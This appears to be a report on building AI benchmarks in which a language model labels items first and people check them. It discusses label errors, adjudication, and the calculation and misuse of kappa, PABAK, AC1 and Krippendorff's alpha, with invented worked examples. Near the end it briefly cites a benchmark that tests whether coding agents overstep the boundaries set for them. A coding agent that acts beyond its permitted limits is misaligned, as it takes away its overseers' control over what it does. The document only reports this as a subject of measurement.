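# Using a language model for first labels and people to check them in benchmark construction: agreement, bias and filtering

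## How a benchmark is labelled by a model and checked by people

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases, called items, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An item can be a maths question, a patient's notes with a question about them, or a chatbot's reply to classify. Each item has a reference label, which is the answer the finished benchmark treats as correct. The model being measured, called the tested model, answers every item. A script compares its answers with the reference labels, and the score is the share that match.

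That comparison is reliable only if the labels are correct. SVAMP, a set of school-level word problems, has an item about someone with 14 bags, each holding the same number of cookies, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The reference label is 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found this error when they rechecked parts of fifteen popular benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. For most of the fifteen, wrong labels and badly written questions accounted for more than half of the apparent model failures. Such errors also hide real failures, because once scores reach about 95%, researchers tend to blame the remaining misses on bad labels and move on to a harder benchmark without checking which are real.

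Wrong labels also persist, because builders freeze labels at release and other builders copy them into new benchmarks (Land and Bikel, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Land and Bikel found errors from GSM8K, a widely used maths set, in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of the same question. One labelling error can therefore keep lowering models' scores on benchmarks whose builders never looked at the original question.

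Many benchmark builders now have a language model, the labelling model, give every item a first-pass label before any person looks at it. People then check the labels. Builders usually do this to save expert time. In medicine, a single label may require a physician to read a chart and exercise clinical judgement, so sets that physicians label in full tend to stay small, according to Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark they audited, MedCalc-Bench, avoided that limit by using GPT-4, but at least 27% of its test labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute. Cheaper kinds of labelling are also hard to scale by hand. *Auto-Features* (2026), a collection of car adverts with the cars' features marked, needed an automatic annotator to grow beyond 430 adverts.

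### The usual order of work

Labelling starts with a guideline that defines each label and gives examples, including awkward ones. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling operation at Meta in which researchers or product owners write the guideline, annotators do most of the labelling, and auditors, who have more experience and higher pay, review the annotators' work.

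Next, people label a pilot sample independently, because two people who discuss each case will agree for reasons unrelated to the guideline. They then compare results, revise the guideline wherever they read it differently, and try again. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes this cycle of writing, testing and revising as the standard procedure, with full-scale labelling starting only once the labels are consistent enough. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advisers, domain experts revised the draft guideline, then two annotators labelled the pilot set repeatedly until their agreement stabilised. When a model will do most of the labelling, the pilot also supplies human labels for testing the model.

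The labelling model then gets the guideline in its prompt and labels the whole set. People check some or all of its labels. They may see the model's label with the item and accept or change it, or they may label the item blind, without seeing the model's label.

Some items will now have two different labels. The builder can send them to adjudication, where another judge or a more expert one chooses the label, or can drop them. Dropping them is quick and simple, but it removes items that were hard enough for the labellers to disagree on, which changes what the benchmark tests.

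The last step before release is an audit of the finished labels, which can reveal faults that have little to do with anyone's judgement. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one of the researchers relabelled 420 items with the automatic scores hidden. The two sets of labels differed on 42 items. The software that extracted answers from the models' responses caused 40 of these differences, and only one was a labelling error.

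### Which items people check

Projects differ most in how much of the model's output a person ever sees.

The most thorough option is to check every item. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MER-Bench*, a benchmark in which models rework gloomy internet memes into cheerful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the emotion in each meme and drafted a plan for changing it. Four annotators then checked each candidate, and experts settled the disagreements that the annotators could not resolve. The finished set has 3,117 memes, so the annotators made more than 12,000 checks, not counting those on rejected candidates. Checking every item this way would be too expensive for most projects if the benchmark were ten times larger.

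A builder can instead have people check a sample of the model's labels and accept the rest. *IncompeBench* (Clavié, Turner and colleagues, 2026) pairs search queries with pieces of music. Gemini 3 Pro graded about 128,000 pairs for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and people reviewed 385 of the grades, or roughly 0.3%. Even a sample this small can indicate how often the model errs and in which direction. The grade of 1, for partial relevance, was the least reliable. Reviewers upheld it only 83% of the time, and when they changed it, they nearly always lowered it to 0. The sample cannot show which of the unreviewed grades are wrong, so the team also made a stricter version of the benchmark that leaves out all tangential matches.

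A middle option between these two is to have people check only the doubtful items, which requires a way to identify them. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used disagreement among models. Each item pairs a paragraph from a company's financial statements with a paragraph of the international accounting rules, and the label says whether the company's text complies, does not comply, or falls outside the rule. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs. They agreed unanimously on 11,161, and those labels went into the benchmark with no human check. Three junior analysts labelled the other 8,839 blind, and two senior specialists adjudicated the cases that the analysts split on or flagged as difficult. The team dropped two pairs that remained unresolved.

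This puts human effort where the models visibly struggle, which is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it assumes that the models are right when they all agree. Akasukpe and colleagues note that language models share training data, which breaks the assumption of independent errors behind many methods of combining labels. If all three models misread an accounting rule in the same way, the item never reaches a person. The labels on the doubtful items may also be wrong. Only one junior analyst labelled each doubtful pair outside an overlap of 163, and on the 161 pairs that all three analysts labelled, any two of them agreed only about 66% of the time.

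### From tagging words to judging meaning

People were correcting machine-made labels long before language models. The Brown Corpus is a collection of a million words of American English from the 1960s. A program gave the words their first part-of-speech tags (noun, verb, adjective and so on) and was right about 70% of the time, and people spent years correcting the tags.

By the 1990s the practice was routine, and an experiment supported it. Before building the Penn Treebank, a much larger collection of tagged text, Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990), in *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, compared tagging by hand with correcting the output of an automatic tagger. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics did both, on eight samples of about 2,000 words. As Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz later summarised the results, tagging by hand took 44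 minutes per 1,000 words and correcting took 20. Annotators disagreed on 7.2% of words when tagging by hand and 4.1% when correcting. Their error rates, measured against a carefully checked version, were 5.4% and 4.0% respectively.

Correcting did better on all three measures, though the design probably exaggerated its advantage a little. Every annotator tagged first and corrected afterwards, and their training had included fifteen hours of correcting and only six of tagging. In the 1990 report, the tagger's raw output on the texts that the annotators corrected differed from the checked version on 7.8% of words. After correction, 4.0% of words still differed, so trained linguists who were looking for mistakes had removed only about half of the differences.

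Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied which errors remain when people correct a tagger's output. Starting from a good tagger's output, their two annotators needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences, compared with roughly 7.5 and 11.5 minutes without it, and they agreed with each other more. But one of them began to mark past participles as adjectives, an error the tagger often made. Two annotators and a few dozen sentences are weak evidence, but the result shows how checking a machine's labels can make the final labels more consistent while leaving some of them wrong in the same way as the machine's.

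Language models widened the range of things a machine could label first. A part-of-speech tagger does a narrow task with detailed rules. A language model can also label whether a comment is relevant to a post, which of two answers is better, or whether a reply breaks a safety policy. *Large language models as first-pass filters for corpus annotation* (Míguez-Rego, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind. In one, from 2024, GPT-4 marked up the parts of apologies in English conversation and got 92.7% of 1,000 examples fully right, against 95.4% for a human coder. The researchers proposed using the model for a "first pass" that a person would then validate. Wang and colleagues tried the same arrangement on social media comments, with annotators deciding on qualities such as whether a comment was funny or emotionally supportive. They warned that annotators may rely too heavily on the model's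 answers. That concern seems stronger here than in part-of-speech tagging, because a checker who doubts the model's label for whether a comment is funny has no detailed rules to consult.

### Agreement, correctness and validity

Builders often defend their labels by reporting that the labellers agreed, which is evidence of something narrower than it may sound. It helps to distinguish three properties.

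Labellers agree on an item when they give it the same label, so agreement can be computed from the labels alone. The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items on which two labellers match. The most common refinement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the matches expected by chance.

A label is correct if it matches the right answer. Ye and colleagues define the right answer for their medical items as the one a conscientious physician would give, and they treat the reference label as an estimate of it, which can be wrong. If an item has one right answer and two labellers disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but labellers who agree can also be wrong. For example, if a guideline for spotting threats doesn't mention role-play, two careful people might both wrongly pass a threat because a fictional character makes it. Artstein therefore treats agreement as necessary for correct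 labels but not sufficient. After comparing the model's labels with people's, *Auto-Features* claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

It can be hard to determine whether a label is correct. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) studied faulty labels in data about which answers people prefer. One language model acting as arbitrator confirmed 191 errors in the test set, but at least two of three arbitrators confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The arbitrators differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

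Validity concerns the benchmark as a whole. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a score supports claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. A set of chatbot replies could have a correct label on every item and still consist entirely of short exchanges in English, so a high score would be little evidence about long conversations in Hindi. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered at least some evidence of validity. Many were also meant to measure concepts without a settled definition, such as harmlessness, which is a problem that better labelling cannot fix.

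Terminology differs between papers. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz used "validity" for what this report calls correctness when they wrote that consistency "tells us nothing about the validity of the annotators' corrections". They then measured correctness separately.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company wants to test how well models can moderate content. It collects 1,000 replies written by AI systems, and each needs a reference label, either "violates the policy" or "complies". 700 are easy to label, such as a flat refusal to help with a fraud, which complies. The other 300 are hard, such as a reply that declines to write a scam email but then explains at length what makes such emails convincing.

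A model labels the replies first, and one person labels all 1,000 blind for comparison. The figures are invented and stay the same each time the example appears. The example also assumes that someone knows the right label for every reply, which no real benchmark builder does.

| Replies | Number | Labelling model right | Person labelling blind right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 658 (94%) | 665 (95%) |
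| Hard | 300 | 192 (64%) | 225 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 890 (89%) |

Overall, the model is only four points less accurate than the person, but most of that gap comes from the hard replies. The person gets 7 more labels right than the model on the 700 easy replies and 33 more on the 300 hard ones. The hard replies make up 30% of the set but account for 108 of the model's 150 errors and 75 of the person's 110.

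Because there are only two labels, if the model and the person both mislabel a reply, they have given it the same label, and the company would count that reply as an agreement.

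## Computing and reading Cohen's kappa

Two labellers will match on some items even if neither has read them. If a person and a model each chose between two labels by coin toss, they would agree on about half the replies. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960, in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, to correct for this chance agreement. Kappa is quick to calculate but harder to interpret, because it depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the labellers match. Researchers still disagree about what to do when one label is rare.

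### The calculation

Suppose the company testing content moderation starts with a pilot of 200 replies. One person and the model each label them without seeing the other's labels. These counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Model: violates | Model: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: violates | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Person: complies | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| Total | 105 | 95 | 200 |

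Observed agreement, written po, is (80 + 80) / 200 = 0.80.

Chance agreement, written pe, is the share of replies on which the two labellers would match if each kept using the two labels as often as in the table but handed them out at random. The person chose "violates" for 95 of 200 replies (0.475) and the model for 105 (0.525). At random, they would both choose "violates" on 0.475 × 0.525 = 0.249 of the replies and both choose "complies" on 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249. Adding the two unrounded products gives pe = 0.499. Then

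kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe) = (0.80 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499) = 0.60

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Chance would produce about 100 matches, and the labellers had 160, so they achieved 60 of the 100 extra matches available. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when labellers match less often than chance.

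A different 200 replies would have given a somewhat different kappa. A simple formula for the standard error is

standard error = √(po(1 − po) / n) / (1 − pe) = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) / 0.501 = 0.056

where n is the number of items. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.60 gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.71. That is wide for a pilot that took someone a day or two, and it covers only the luck of which replies were in the sample. It doesn't cover the possibility that another person would have labelled them differently.

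Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of the disagreements. Suppose the model alone had chosen "violates" on all 40 disputed replies, with 80 agreed replies of each kind as before. The model would clearly be stricter than the person, yet kappa would be 0.62, slightly higher than with the mixed disagreements. Kappa would rise because the two labellers' rates of choosing "violates" would be further apart, which lowers the agreement expected by chance, while the number of matches would stay at 160.

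### The same agreement with rare violations

The first pilot had violations and compliant replies in roughly equal numbers. Most chatbot replies break no rule, so a pilot drawn at random would look more like this:

| | Model: violates | Model: complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: violates | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Person: complies | 25 | 155 | 180 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The labellers again match on 160 replies, so po is still 0.80. But the person now chooses "complies" 90% of the time and the model 85%, so they would often match even if they labelled without reading the replies. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.78, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.09. Chance would produce 156 matches, and the labellers had 4 more, out of a possible 44.

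The simple standard error gives an interval of −0.16 to 0.34, which is too wide because the formula ignores that po and pe rise and fall together from sample to sample. The fuller large-sample formula gives about −0.07 to 0.25. Both intervals include zero, so the company could not rule out from this pilot that the model's "violates" labels match the person's only by chance.

The kappa of 0.09 seems to reflect poor agreement on violations, although the labellers disagree no more often than before. The person found 20 violations and the model found 30, but they had only 5 in common. Agreement per class is twice the number of items that both labellers put in a class, divided by the total number of times either of them used that label. It is 10 / 50 = 0.20 for "violates" and 310 / 350 = 0.89 for "complies". In the first pilot both figures were 0.80.

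So the low kappa reveals a real problem. To build a benchmark that tests whether models catch violations, the company needs to know which replies are violations, and its two labellers agree on hardly any of them.

### PABAK and AC1

Researchers have proposed replacements for kappa that stay high when one label dominates, and benchmark papers mainly use two of them. Both keep Cohen's fraction and change only the value of pe.

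The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets chance agreement to what it would be if labellers picked every label equally often. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which uses a model to judge simulated legal conversations, gives the general form, in which pe is 1/k for k labels. With two labels, PABAK simplifies to 2po − 1, so both pilots, with 80% raw agreement, have a PABAK of 0.60. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that the result depends only on observed agreement. Prevalence therefore doesn't affect PABAK, but PABAK is just raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information to it.

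PABAK also depends on the number of available labels. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a PABAK of 0.840 for 92.0% agreement. That is the value for two labels, but the annotators had four to choose from, and the four-label formula gives 0.89.

AC1 has a more elaborate rationale. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from the idea that labellers guess on some items and are certain on the rest, and he assumes that they are right whenever they are certain. Agreement by chance then requires at least one guess. With two labels, a guess matches the other label half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of items on which somebody guessed. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the average share of "violates" labels,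 his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when every item gets the same one. Halving it gives

pe = 2p(1 − p)

In the first pilot, p is 0.50, pe is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.60. In the second, p is 0.125, pe is 0.219 and AC1 is 0.74. AC1 is higher in the second pilot, where the labellers agree on almost no violations.

In a more extreme, made-up third case, the person's labels are the same as in the second pilot, but a different model labels every reply "complies" regardless of its content.

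| | Balanced pilot | Rare violations | Rare violations, model always "complies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "violates" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Agreement on "complies" | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

In this example, a model that never flags anything would score higher than the real model on observed agreement, PABAK and AC1. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between a model and people. The model that never flags anything would meet that threshold, but the real model would not.

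### The dispute over low kappas

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, called it a paradox that observers who agree nearly all the time can have a kappa near zero. They worked in medicine, where the condition a doctor is looking for is often rare. In a companion paper the same year, they argued that no single figure solves the problem and that researchers should report agreement on positive cases separately from agreement on negative cases. Many papers in 2026 nonetheless cite them as grounds for replacing kappa with PABAK or AC1.

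Gwet's argument for replacing kappa has some merit. He shows that when each labeller is equally accurate on both classes and the two make errors independently, prevalence affects kappa but not observed agreement. For example, two such labellers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of items whatever the mix of classes. Although their accuracy stays the same, kappa is 0.64 when half the items are violations and 0.25 when 5% are.

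Their labels, however, have become much less useful. In 1,000 replies with 50 violations, one of these labellers would catch 45 and would also flag 95 of the 950 compliant replies, so only about a third of the "violates" labels would be right. With an even mix of violations and compliant replies, 90% would be right. Kappa is a poor measure of a labeller's skill, because the same labeller gets different values on different collections. It is a better guide to whether the labels on a particular collection can be trusted, which is what a benchmark builder needs to know.

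AC1 also estimates guessing poorly when a labelling model falls back on "complies" whenever it is unsure. Gwet takes a lopsided spread of labels as a sign that labellers were mostly certain, which may be fair for clinicians who recognise a rare disease when they see it. But each time the model falls back on "complies", the spread becomes more lopsided and AC1 rises, even though the model was unsure.

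Gwet's illustration is a more extreme case of the pattern in the rare-violations pilot. Two raters sort 125 people into a positive and a negative category and agree on 94.4% of them. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that assumes both raters apply each label at the same rate, is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive because he expects such raters to be reliable. But all 118 agreements are on "positive". One rater put two people in the negative category, and the other put five different people there. AC1 for the same counts is 0.94.

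#### Recent cases

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) also reports high agreement with a low kappa, in this case among expert reviewers. A language model annotated the reasoning steps of AI agents as a graph, and three domain experts independently marked its annotations as correct or incorrect on 25 runs. The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of the annotations, but kappa was 0.067 and PABAK was 0.853. The paper attributes the low kappa to the prevalence of "correct" marks and takes PABAK as confirmation that disagreements are rare.

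The experts rarely disagree, but they also barely agree about which annotations are wrong. The published percentages for the graph's nodes imply that the first expert rejected about 39, the second rejected about 4, and they disagreed on 43, so they rejected no node in common. The model's error rate, which the check was meant to measure, is 7% by the first expert's labels and below 1% by the second's, a tenfold difference.

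The first and third experts agreed more closely. Their figures are consistent with the first expert rejecting 26 nodes and the third rejecting only 3, all of which the first had also rejected. Kappa is 0.197 for this pair and −0.014 for the other, while PABAK differs little, at 0.889 and 0.841.

Zhao and colleagues went further and left kappa out, saying that it is known to fall sharply on skewed data. Their annotators compared pairs of answers that were meant to be equivalent apart from citation formatting. Both annotators labelled 183 of the 200 pairs equivalent. On the other 17, at least one saw a difference, and they gave the same label to only one of them. The AC1 of 0.918 does not show how rarely they agreed on those 17.

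Another set in the same study shows that skewed labels don't necessarily make kappa low. It has 100 pairs in which one answer has a moderately better chain of reasoning. Both annotators preferred that answer in 91 pairs and gave matching labels on the other 9. Because they agreed on every pair, kappa is 1 despite the skew. This set mattered most for the paper's main claim, so reporting kappa would have helped the paper.

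*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events in videos, also chose AC1 because its annotators judged most items "acceptable". It reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879, and concludes that its quality checks are highly reliable. Readers can test such a claim without the underlying counts if there are two labels, because the chance terms of AC1 and Scott's pi then add up to 1, so Scott's pi can be calculated from observed agreement and AC1. For the surgery videos, *AnyGroundBench* gives 83% agreement and an AC1 of 0.782. If the check had two outcomes, Scott's pi is only about 0.2 (between 0.1 and 0.3, allowing for rounding).

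*BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical question-answering benchmark in Bangla, handles the same situation more carefully. Its two raters each accepted 95.0% of the pairs they checked. They agreed on 90.4%, just under the 90.5% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.011 with an interval of −0.050 to 0.029. The paper reports an AC1 of 0.894 and a PABAK of 0.808, but it also publishes the full counts and states that it does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. It argues that the benchmark is still sound because a pair needed both raters' approval to be included.

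That rule removes every pair that either rater rejected. But based on the figures, the two raters agreed on rejecting only about 0.2% of pairs, so they found almost entirely different faults. A third rater whose rejections overlapped as little with theirs would reject about 5% of the remaining pairs.

Kappa gives little credit for matches on a label that nearly every item gets. These papers, including *AnyGroundBench*, avoid kappa for that reason, but other researchers choose it for the same reason. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), models judge replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers used kappa because they expected one verdict to dominate and regarded kappa as robust to such imbalance. Against the human consensus, Gemini had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Whether kappa's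 treatment of common labels is a flaw depends on whether the rare label matters, which it usually does in safety benchmarks.

#### When a low kappa is uninformative

A kappa near zero sometimes gives no information about the labellers. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports a kappa of exactly 0.000 on subsets where one annotator used the same label throughout. The formula guarantees this result. If one labeller always chooses "complies", the two match only where the other also chooses "complies", and chance would produce exactly that many matches. Kappa would therefore be zero whether the annotator was careless or the subset contained nothing to flag.

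RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is better, produced the same result because its standard loading script put the better response first in every pair. The correct answer was always "A", so every model that judged the pairs had a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) shuffled the order and measured kappas between 0.62 and 0.90 on the same data.

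When kappa is low, it is sensible to look at the disagreements, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) did. It tests whether coding agents overstep the boundaries set for them, which they rarely do on some measures. Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one measure and about zero on two others. The researchers say the rarity of violations mechanically deflated the low values. But when they read the judges' reasoning, they found the disagreements concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect that the judges lose track of how much an agent has used in total. If so, the judges have a specific weakness that the researchers would have had little reason to look for if they had computed only AC1.

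### Ties and the gap between agreement and kappa

Prevalence is not the only reason that kappa can fall far below raw agreement. Sometimes the two figures describe different items.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 language models as judges on benchmarks including MT-Bench, where both people and models read two answers to a question and pick A, B or a tie. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well models judge. They attribute the gap to the balanced mix of A, B and tie labels, which they say raises chance agreement.

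Balanced labels can't produce the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511. If three labels are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.775, a gap of 7.5 points. For chance correction alone to produce the larger gap, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which would require one label to make up about four fifths of the data.

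The more likely explanation is that the paper defines raw agreement and kappa over different sets of comparisons. Its raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people labelled a tie, while its kappa appears to cover all three labels. A rough calculation supports this: if chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.48, which is typical of the stronger judges, corresponds to about 65% agreement on the full set.

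The original MT-Bench paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), reported almost the same contrast for GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were left out and 66% when they were included. Random judges would agree half the time without ties and a third of the time with them. On this reading, for a judge with 85% agreement, leaving out ties accounts for about 20 points of the gap and correcting for chance accounts for about 17.

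The results on RewardBench are consistent with the same explanation. RewardBench has no ties, and shuffling made A and B about equally common, so kappa should be close to 2po − 1. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reference labels 94.3% of the time, so its kappa should be about 0.886, and the measured value was 0.879. The average gap across judges on this benchmark was only about 10 points.

Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa as the main figure, with raw agreement beside it. That advice is still reasonable, provided both are calculated on the same items. Ties are often the hardest comparisons to judge, and a benchmark builder who drops them from only one figure will mistake the effect of using different items for the effect of correcting for chance agreement.

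### Ordered labels and more than two labellers

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. That suits labels like "violates" and "complies" but not relevance grades from 0 to 3, where confusing a 2 with a 3 is a smaller error than confusing a 0 with a 3. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a penalty. It adds up the penalties in the actual labels, divides by the total expected by chance, and subtracts the result from 1. With linear weights, the penalty is the number of steps between the two grades, so 0 against 3 has three times the penalty of 2 against 3. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of that number, so 0 against 3 has nine times the penalty.

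The choice of weights can change kappa substantially even when the labels stay the same. Suppose two people use four grades equally often, match on half the items and are one step apart on the rest. Their kappa is 0.33 without weights, 0.60 with linear weights and 0.80 with quadratic weights. Readers therefore can't interpret a weighted kappa unless the paper names the weights. A valid test also needs enough items. In *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, Cicchetti and Fleiss found by simulation that the minimum was between 20 and 100, depending on the number of grades.

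Cohen's kappa compares two labellers. With more, a builder can average it over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of labels on every item, though not from the same people. For Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of labeller pairs that match on each item, averaged over all items. If three people split two against one, one of the three pairs matches, so the item scores one third. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all labels.

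Fleiss' kappa pools agreement across all pairs of labellers, so its value depends on who the labellers are. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* calculated it for one human screener and three runs of the same model. Three of the six pairs therefore compare the model with itself. A model that repeats its own mistakes would raise the figure without agreeing any better with the person. The study also reports kappa, PABAK and AC1 between the human and the model.

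Pooling different kinds of judgement has a similar effect. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had people rate answers on four dimensions, including completeness and whether the answer stayed within its scope. Pooling all the ratings gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 and an average weighted kappa of 0.59, both higher than the average of the values for the separate dimensions. Some dimensions get higher ratings than others, and raters who have noticed only that will agree more often than the chance rate calculated from the pooled ratings. The paper therefore advises reading agreement separately for each dimension.

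Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures because it works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with ordered grades. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For two labellers and unordered labels, it is usually close to kappa. Across Norman and colleagues' 21 judges and three benchmarks, the two never differed by more than about 0.03.

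Alpha, like kappa, falls when one label dominates. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), first-pass annotators, medical experts and fact checkers looked for errors in chatbots' medical answers. Alpha was low within each group despite moderate to high raw agreement. Most of the first-pass annotators' labels were "no error", while most of the experts' and fact checkers' labels were "error". The paper kept alpha rather than switching to a statistic with a higher value, and concluded that the experts' and fact checkers' judgements should count as further evidence, not as the final truth.

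Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case for alpha in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They gave six models the same replies in six languages and measured whether each model's verdict stayed the same. One question was whether the reply was a refusal. Refusals were very rare among 300 replies on subjects such as financial advice. On these replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched itself 99.88% of the time and Cohere's Command-A 99.89%, but their alphas were 0.86 and 0.00. They conclude that when agreement is this high and alpha this low, the agreement reflects how common one label is, not how reliable the judge is.

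Those alphas rest on very few refusal verdicts. Gemini's figures imply that it recorded a refusal seven or eight times in about 1,800 verdicts, mostly on the same replies in different languages, which is some evidence of consistency. Command-A's figures are exactly what a single "refusal" verdict in 1,800 would produce, which is too little data to show whether the model is reliable, even though its alpha is zero. GPT-4o mini never recorded a refusal, so its alpha is undefined, because no disagreement is expected and the formula divides by zero.

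### The Landis and Koch bands

Papers often translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's word |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

No study showed that labels in a higher band of Landis and Koch's scale were good enough for any purpose. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still recommended the scale as a useful guideline. Fleiss later offered another scale, with no better evidence behind it, in which a kappa above 0.75 is excellent and one from 0.40 to 0.75 is fair to good.

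Authors also misstate the bands. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) says that earlier research treats any kappa above 0.6 as almost perfect. It then calls its own kappa of 0.68 substantial, which matches Landis and Koch's scale but contradicts its previous statement.

A fixed scale can't work well because kappa depends on things other than the quality of the labelling, including prevalence and the number of labels. If two labellers are each right 85% of the time and their errors fall at random among the wrong labels, their kappa is 0.49 with two equally common labels, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. The same accuracy can therefore be rated moderate or substantial, depending on the number of labels. Sampling error makes it harder still to assign a kappa to one band. The balanced pilot's kappa of 0.60 is on the border between moderate and substantial,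 and its interval extends well into both.

Landis and Koch's scale is even less suitable for AC1 than for kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (2013), one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the scale, their agreement is moderate by kappa but substantial by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1, because AC1 values aren't comparable with kappa values. *AnyGroundBench* nonetheless uses it to describe its AC1 values as substantial to near-perfect. It is better to compare a model's kappa with the kappa between two people who label the same items blind.

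### What to report

The most useful thing a builder can publish is the full table of counts, with one labeller's labels in the rows and the other's in the columns. With two labels, the table has four numbers, from which readers can calculate every two-labeller statistic in this section and see which labeller uses the rare label more often. With more labels, the table is larger but still fits in an appendix. If the benchmark has several criteria, each needs its own table because agreement can differ between them. In the psychosis study, the overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 came from values on individual criteria that ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

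A report of kappa should include its confidence interval and the number of items. When a label is rare, the simple standard error is unreliable and a bootstrap is safer. The bootstrap draws items from the sample at random with replacement, recalculates kappa, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Adding suspected violations to the pilot will give a more precise estimate of agreement on that class, but it will also change the prevalence. The resulting kappa therefore describes the enriched pilot, not the whole collection, and the builder has to say how the items were chosen.

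A report should give agreement on each class beside kappa, because it shows where a low value comes from. It can include PABAK and AC1 as extra columns, but they shouldn't replace kappa. It should also state whether ties or unclear items were left out, and whether the person had seen the model's label. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in conversations, kappa between people and the model rose from 0.31 to 0.91 after annotators reviewed the items where they had disagreed with the model, this time with its label and reasons in view. The paper warns that 0.91 is not a measure of independent agreement.

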